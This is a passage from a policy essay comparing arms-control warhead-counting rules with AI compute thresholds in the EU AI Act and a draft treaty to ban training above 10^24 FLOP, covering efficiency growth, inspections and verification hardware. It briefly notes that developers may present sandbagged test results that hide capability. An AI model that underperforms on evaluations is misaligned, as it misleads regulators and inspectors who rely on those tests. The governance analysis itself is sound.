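START I's attributed warhead numbers did not allow this kind of argument. A Minuteman III with one reentry vehicle still counted as carrying three unless the United States followed the downloading procedure. The Soviet claim about the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk was roughly the kind that Article 52 allows, but SALT II counted all the silos anyway.

The Act can allow such claims because the Commission has authority over the companies that make them. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Two rival governments have no higher authority to judge the evidence, and START I's joint commission could act only when both agreed.

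A right of rebuttal also gives developers a reason to present test results that show low capability, so the Commission would face the same difficulties with sandbagging as a treaty's inspectors would.

The consequences of a wrong count differ too. The Act sorts models into two groups without adding them up, so runs of 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP get the same presumption. If the presumption is wrong, the developer has extra work but doesn't have to give up another model, whereas under a maximum-tested rule the United States would have had to give up missiles to stay within the limit.

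### The Commission's powers in use

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and independent evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

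These requests did not designate a model or move the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July. The scientific panel that can issue warnings now has 60 members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. It met in person for the first time on 23 November (the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It is unclear whether the Commission has designated a model below the threshold or accepted a developer's rebuttal. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should make designations easier to follow.

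### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until someone knows how to build such a system safely. The draft has these limits:

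| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| A chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

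Under Article II, any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption is about intent, and the draft has no procedure for rebutting it. A developer with a harmless purpose would have to get an exception beforehand, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology. The draft also counts compute cautiously. Because chips can work with numbers of different precision, it takes the higher of the operations actually performed and their equivalent at a standard precision. START I similarly used the higher of two figures for new missiles.

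Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability itself, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, either. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves a buffer for better methods. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The lower limit on further training is for the 50 to 100 models that had already used more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these can be downloaded freely, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it might stop large modifications.

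They call all of these figures guesses and don't say how long the buffer should last. If efficiency grows 3x a year, the rate they use, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

The buffer also shrinks for small, unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, assuming the chips run at their full rated speed. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take two years, too long to be practical for most secret projects. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell 3x a year, then three years later the same chips could match the capability of that two-year run in 27 days. At 20x a year, Scher's central estimate in his separate work on catch-up progress, they could match it in about five weeks after only one year.

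### Who could lower the threshold

The draft therefore lets the coalition change its thresholds. A technical body led by a Director-General would propose changes. Monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help it notice when smaller runs became more capable. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

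If the Director-General responded to a year of threefold progress by lowering the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, either government could restore the old number by withholding its approval. If the treaty instead included an efficiency factor, the threshold would fall on schedule, perhaps too fast or too slowly, unless both governments agreed to stop it.

Scher and colleagues rely much less on adjusting the threshold than on keeping efficiency from growing.

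### Could efficiency be frozen?

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose models or dramatically reduce the compute they need. It also covers research on training across scattered groups of chips and on better AI chips. An international office would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research for a specific use, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capability.

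Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think limits on compute would fail without such restrictions. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those computers. They worry even more about sudden jumps in efficiency, which give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. An approach to AI outside today's methods might need far less compute.

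SALT II froze the number of reentry vehicles on existing ICBMs at the number already flight-tested, and the other side could watch those tests. The draft treaty has a comparable safeguard for declared training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The developer would have to report its code and data before starting, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list. As long as the inspectors understood the code, efficiency in these runs could stay close to what the listed methods allow.

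As with testing, governments that allowed this much access would hardly need a presumption. The list would also force developers either to reveal methods they already keep secret to get them approved, or to stop using them in any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the most efficient developers would lose the most either way.

Outside the declared runs, inspectors would have to monitor people. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside organisations that once did AI research. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. Tracking a few thousand specialists seems possible for a determined government, but Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative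 approach unnoticed.

AI models can also do some of this work. The draft warns that a model able to automate much of AI research would require controls on how people use models, as well as on training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of that. If models take over more of the research, the number of human specialists will become a poorer guide to how much is being done.

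### What it took to develop 36 innovations

A ban on research might be unnecessary if limits on compute alone stopped most innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this using 36 pre-training methods from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they built on. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, read the paper that introduced each method, added up the operations used to train every model in that paper, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware where he could.

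| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces for the model | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

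The transformer experiments used very little compute by current standards. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could do the same number of operations in 42 minutes at full speed. Developing ZeRO, by contrast, required many chips at once but hardly any training. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, often because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without training a whole model.

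Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a cap. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. This figure probably overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

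The draft treaty is looser than both of these caps. It allows twice as many unmonitored chips, and it limits each training run separately, whereas Barnett added up all the runs behind an innovation.

Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5x a year (95 percent interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and hardware speed grew about 2.1x a year. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. But the growth may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, rather than how much they needed.

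The study counts only the experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large runs. It also excludes secret methods and everything done after pre-training. It gives each innovation the same weight, although the transformer was worth far more than most, and its first experiments would have fit under almost any cap. Gundlach and colleagues, who expect limits on compute to slow progress more, may be right about proving and using a new method, but the early experiments needed so little compute that a cap probably would not stop people from finding one.

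### Disagreement about fixed thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds point out that a fixed number becomes outdated as methods improve, and some advocates agree. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes restricting the largest training runs to a single international body, concedes that a compute threshold could become unviable once advanced models are small and cheap to build. The EU's experts and officials can try to keep up by changing the threshold or designating smaller models, but they can designate a smaller model only after someone has noticed it.

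The advocates also disagree widely about where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight more recent proposals, four of which leave the number open. The other four would prohibit training above 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to more than six years of progress at 3x a year. Some of the spread comes from different aims, since a ban meant to last for decades needs a larger margin than one that negotiators expect to revise. But the spread also suggests that nobody has good evidence of where danger begins.

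Defenders reply that compute is more practical than the alternatives because every AI system needs it, whatever its design, and a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk, which leaves the final judgement to closer examination.

This is a good defence of the European rule, because a provider can contest the classification of a model that the threshold catches by mistake, and the Commission can still designate a model that it misses. The defence applies less well to the draft treaty, whose ban at 10^24 FLOP has to work before anyone can examine the finished model. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft does use compute as a filter, and inspectors review each run. Below 10^22 FLOP, it assumes that small runs are harmless, which is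 true only as long as the restrictions on research work.

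## The conditions that made missile counting work, and whether AI meets them

Attributed warhead numbers worked partly because a missile can lift only a limited weight, its owner has to test it where other countries can watch, and it changes little over decades. AI training shares some of these features, but not the ones that matter most for an efficiency factor.

| Condition | How missiles met it | Does AI meet it? |
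|---|---|---|
| A physical ceiling on the hidden quantity | Throw-weight limited the number of RVs | No, because efficiency has no known ceiling |
| Tests a rival can see | RVs separated in flight, within reach of foreign sensors | Partly, for models that outsiders can use |
| Types that stay fixed | One number could describe a type for years | Partly, because weights stay fixed but capability does not |
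| Quantities that add up | Warheads summed across missiles | Partly, because compute adds up but capability does not |
| Slow change | A new payload took years of testing | No |
| Inspection to fall back on | START I's inspectors checked the attributed maximum | Partly, but most of the methods are unbuilt |

Most published comparisons between nuclear verification and AI deal with inspections, sensors and declarations rather than attributed warhead numbers, but many of their arguments also apply to attribution.

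### Ceilings and breakout time

A missile's reentry vehicles could not weigh more than its throw-weight, the maximum payload it could deliver, so negotiators knew how large their error could be even if they misjudged a rival's engineering. Training compute also has a ceiling, because a given number of chips can perform only so many operations in a month. But no one can calculate a limit on how efficiently developers can turn that compute into capability.

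For a treaty, it might be enough to know how far a rival could get before the next inspection or revision, even if the ultimate limit is unknown. Nuclear inspectors already use a similar estimate. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that they can plan visits around a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Inspectors estimate this from the state's uranium stockpile and enrichment plants. If a state needed 25 kg, for example, and its plants could make 5 kg a month, breakout would take five months, and monthly visits would leave time to respond.

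Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse see no equivalent for AI, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody understands well how performance depends on training compute. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP of effective compute with the reference date's methods, 29 days at an efficiency of 10, and less than three days at an efficiency of 100. Even an inspector who knew the exact number of chips could not tell whether monthly visits were frequent enough.

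To rely less on timing, they propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that would block forbidden computations, such as a training run above an agreed size. This would be a strong way to enforce a compute cap if engineers could make the processor tamper-proof. Somebody would still have to choose the cap, and the processor would not show how much capability a permitted run produced.

### How large the overcount could get

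A maximum-tested rule would have counted the three warheads on a Minuteman III as seven, or 2.3 times the real number, the largest overcount in Lowenthal's main examples. Undercounts were also modest. Figures from the Federation of American Scientists imply that under New START's bomber rule, the real American total was 1.3 times the counted total, and the real Russian total was 1.5 times.

These errors stayed roughly constant as long as the forces did, but an error in an efficiency factor grows every year. The table assumes that efficiency actually triples every year and that cautious negotiators agree on a higher rate.

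| Agreed rate per year | Time until the overcount passes 2.3 | Overcount after one year | Overcount after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 15 months | 2 | 8 |
| 16x | 6 months | 5.3 | About 150 |
| 60x | 3 months | 20 | 8,000 |

A factor might be workable in the case shown in the top row. If negotiators estimated the annual rate to within a factor of two and corrected the total every year, the overcount would never exceed 2, which is less than the Minuteman overcount. But the published estimates differ by far more than a factor of two.

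A number this uncertain might not reassure either government. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons specialist, and James McKeon write that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning, because governments unsure of a rival's capabilities plan for the worst (Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*). An attributed number can serve the same purpose if both governments think it roughly right. American officials might have disliked a count of seven for Minuteman III, but neither government had to wonder whether the true number was 300. If an efficiency factor could be wrong a thousandfold, each government would probably keep its own secret estimate and plan around it.

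### Making AI tests visible

When a missile flew, both governments could observe and count the objects it released. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements like this, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. Its example is the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from the outside but had different warhead arrangements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20, so inspectors had to tell them apart. There is no comparable way to establish in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

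A rival can test the models a developer sells, though hidden models and sandbagging limit what it can learn. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests do not show how a model was trained, which an outsider would need to know to work out its efficiency.

An agreement could create a visible test where none exists naturally. Baker and colleagues describe confidential computing, a security feature on some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. A developer would supply its model and a rival government its test questions, and the chip would release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and a group called OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could hack current versions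 of the feature, so a treaty would need more secure chips. Even then, the developer could withhold its best model.

### When the weights stay the same and the capability does not

A better harness or further fine-tuning can make an old test result out of date. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using secure hardware to confirm that the code and weights in a test are the same ones the developer uses in practice. A treaty could then define a type more broadly, as a model together with its harness, and require a new test whenever the developer changed either. This would work reasonably well for models in monitored data centres, though developers change their software often and would spend a lot of time on tests.

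It would not catch a developer who fine-tuned a copy of the model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because checking smaller ones would intrude on much more ordinary computing. Fine-tuning can use far less computing than that.

### Warheads add up, but capability does not

A hundred missiles with three warheads each carry 300 warheads, and a rival has to worry about all 300. START I could therefore set one ceiling of 6,000 warheads and leave each government considerable freedom to choose its mix of weapons. AI capability does not add up this way. A hundred models that can each do a one-hour programming task do not add up to a model that can do a hundred-hour task, and ten separate training runs of 10^24 FLOP do not produce the model that one run of 10^25 FLOP would.

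The ceiling in the efficiency-factor rule applies to each training run rather than to a total, which makes overcounting more serious. If a treaty overcounted one missile, a country could make room under the total by giving up another. But a developer whose run is overcounted and put above the ceiling cannot do that run at all, however many others it gives up.

Errors also average out over a large force. A rule that credited every SS-18 with fourteen warheads would have overcounted the missiles that carried one warhead by a factor of 14, but the whole force of 308 missiles by only a factor of 2. Averaging doesn't help a limit on individual training runs, because the count has to be right for the most capable model.

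A single violation could also matter more with AI. Hiding one SS-18 would have put the Soviet Union ten warheads over a ceiling of 6,000, which would hardly have changed the balance, but one hidden training run could produce the most capable model in the world. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas an AI race might give the winner a lasting monopoly. He calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that it can help with the design of verification but doesn't show that rivals would want the same kind of restraint.

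Training compute can be added up across clusters, which helps with part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips could carry out one large run together, and that inspectors could detect this only by adding up the clusters' work. Baker and colleagues similarly note that violations too small to matter individually could matter together, such as unreported work split between a declared data centre and a secret one. They suggest a margin of safety, for example by looking for violations half as large as would cause concern.

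Governments could also agree on a ceiling for all the AI chips a country operates. This would be much closer to a warhead ceiling, because chips can be added up across data centres and each government could decide how to use its share. It would limit how much AI work a country could do at once, but not how capable its best model could become.

### Copying a trained model

The United States had to build each additional Trident II, and each missile counted when it was in a launch tube. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy for almost nothing. A rule that counts training runs would count the model once, whether the owner runs one copy or thousands.

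Running copies of a model takes chips. If each copy needed eight, 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies at a time. A limit on chips would therefore limit the number of active copies. This limit would be separate from the one on training, and calculating it would not require an efficiency factor for the training run.

Copying also makes a violation hard to reverse. A government with too many warheads on a missile could remove some and let inspectors check, but a developer that deletes a forbidden model cannot prove that no copy survives. Daley therefore says that detecting a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated penalties such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

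Scher and Thiergart think that many rules on the use of AI would require monitoring every copy of a model, which they consider difficult. One approach they find promising is to secure the weights inside a particular data centre and monitor it closely. That would make a model somewhat more like a missile in a silo, but it could not help with models that people have already downloaded.

### Numbers that have to last

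In 1987 the two governments agreed to count each Minuteman III as carrying three warheads, and START I was still using that number when it expired in 2009. An efficiency factor could not stay fixed for nearly that long. Even at 3x a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 30 billion over 22 years, which also suggests that no measured rate can safely be extended that far.

The usual reply is to keep updating the limits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says a compute threshold would ideally change so that it still covers high-risk development as algorithms improve. The chips that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose could receive new rules through software updates if enough parties approved. This would make a new limit easy to put in place, but governments would still have to agree on it.

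In their later work, Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on compute or capability could last. As chips become faster and more plentiful and algorithms improve, they think preventing violations indefinitely is probably unviable. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If that took too long, governments could gain time by restricting chip production and perhaps the most compute-intensive research on algorithms.

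An efficiency factor would be more workable in a temporary arrangement like this, since it would need to be roughly right for two or three years instead of twenty. Based on the table above, it could still be badly wrong within the first year.

Daley also notes that better algorithms change what a compute threshold means. Under the agreement Daley analyses, the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them, so that neither was taken by surprise. Because the agreement would not cap capability, a poor efficiency factor would do less harm. An overcount would lead to some unnecessary declarations rather than a ban, though an undercount would still let some important runs go unreported.

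### What inspectors could do

START I backed its attributed numbers with inspections. AI has no international inspectors yet, but several researchers think inspections could work there too.

Baker's 2023 study is the most detailed case for optimism based on nuclear history. He examined how well verification had worked under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group had no known major failure. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the only accusation of a serious secret violation was the United States' claim that Russia had developed and tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty. Baker adds that neither country is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than it was allowed, so nobody knows whether verification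 would have caught such an attempt.

Under a weaker system, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. After the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had come close to building a weapon, many governments gave the agency more power to look for undeclared sites.

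Baker concludes that, with preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become about as difficult as tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete system early and make it easy to strengthen, as they did with IAEA inspections, which expanded from research reactors to all declared nuclear facilities.

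Baker also lists differences that make AI harder to verify. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to verify what software does. But production of advanced chips is much more concentrated than production of nuclear material. Baker is optimistic mainly about tracking chips and what they do, which supports confidence in declared training compute more than in any estimate of efficiency.

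The 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues describes six layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could in principle detect both false declarations and undeclared activity, so the system could still work if one failed. The last three could start fairly soon, but the first three could probably be evaded until engineers had done much more work on them.

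*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that it should be possible to verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Scher and Thiergart add that governments could often use physical inspections where the technology is not ready.

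### Whether governments would allow it

IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German article on arms control for AI, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. It says nuclear weapons are not necessarily easier to verify just because they are physical and countable, and points out that New START's inspections covered only part of each arsenal. Nuclear verification did have gaps, and Baker notes that START I even let a government suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. But the warhead numbers attributed to missiles were still somewhat useful without inspectors, because satellites could count silos. Without inspectors, a rival would be unsure both how much compute an AI developer had used for training and how efficiently it had used it.

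Political conditions also seem to largely explain why some treaties had better verification than others. *Trust but Quantify*, an analysis by Wan, Miars and colleagues published by Uppsala University, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks and how much access inspectors had. START I came first with 58.69 and New START second with 56.84. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention got only 18.82. The analysis attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other.

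The team chose the weights behind the scores, and the project came out of a two-day research event, so small differences in score mean little. Even so, START I's high score shows that its attributed numbers were part of an unusually intrusive treaty and did not replace inspection. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties to transfer to AI much more easily than deep access to models and training data.

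Daley explains why access could be hard to negotiate even between governments that wanted an agreement. Inspectors who check a data centre might learn how a leading developer works, or which facilities support national security. The host government would therefore restrict what they could see, leaving more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access, which would revive the fear of spying. Better tools for analysing the data could make this worse, because they would help inspectors find secrets as well as violations. Daley expects governments rather than scientists to decide how much doubt is acceptable, as they did in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

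Some analysts oppose AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. For now, Washington and Beijing have agreed only to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development.
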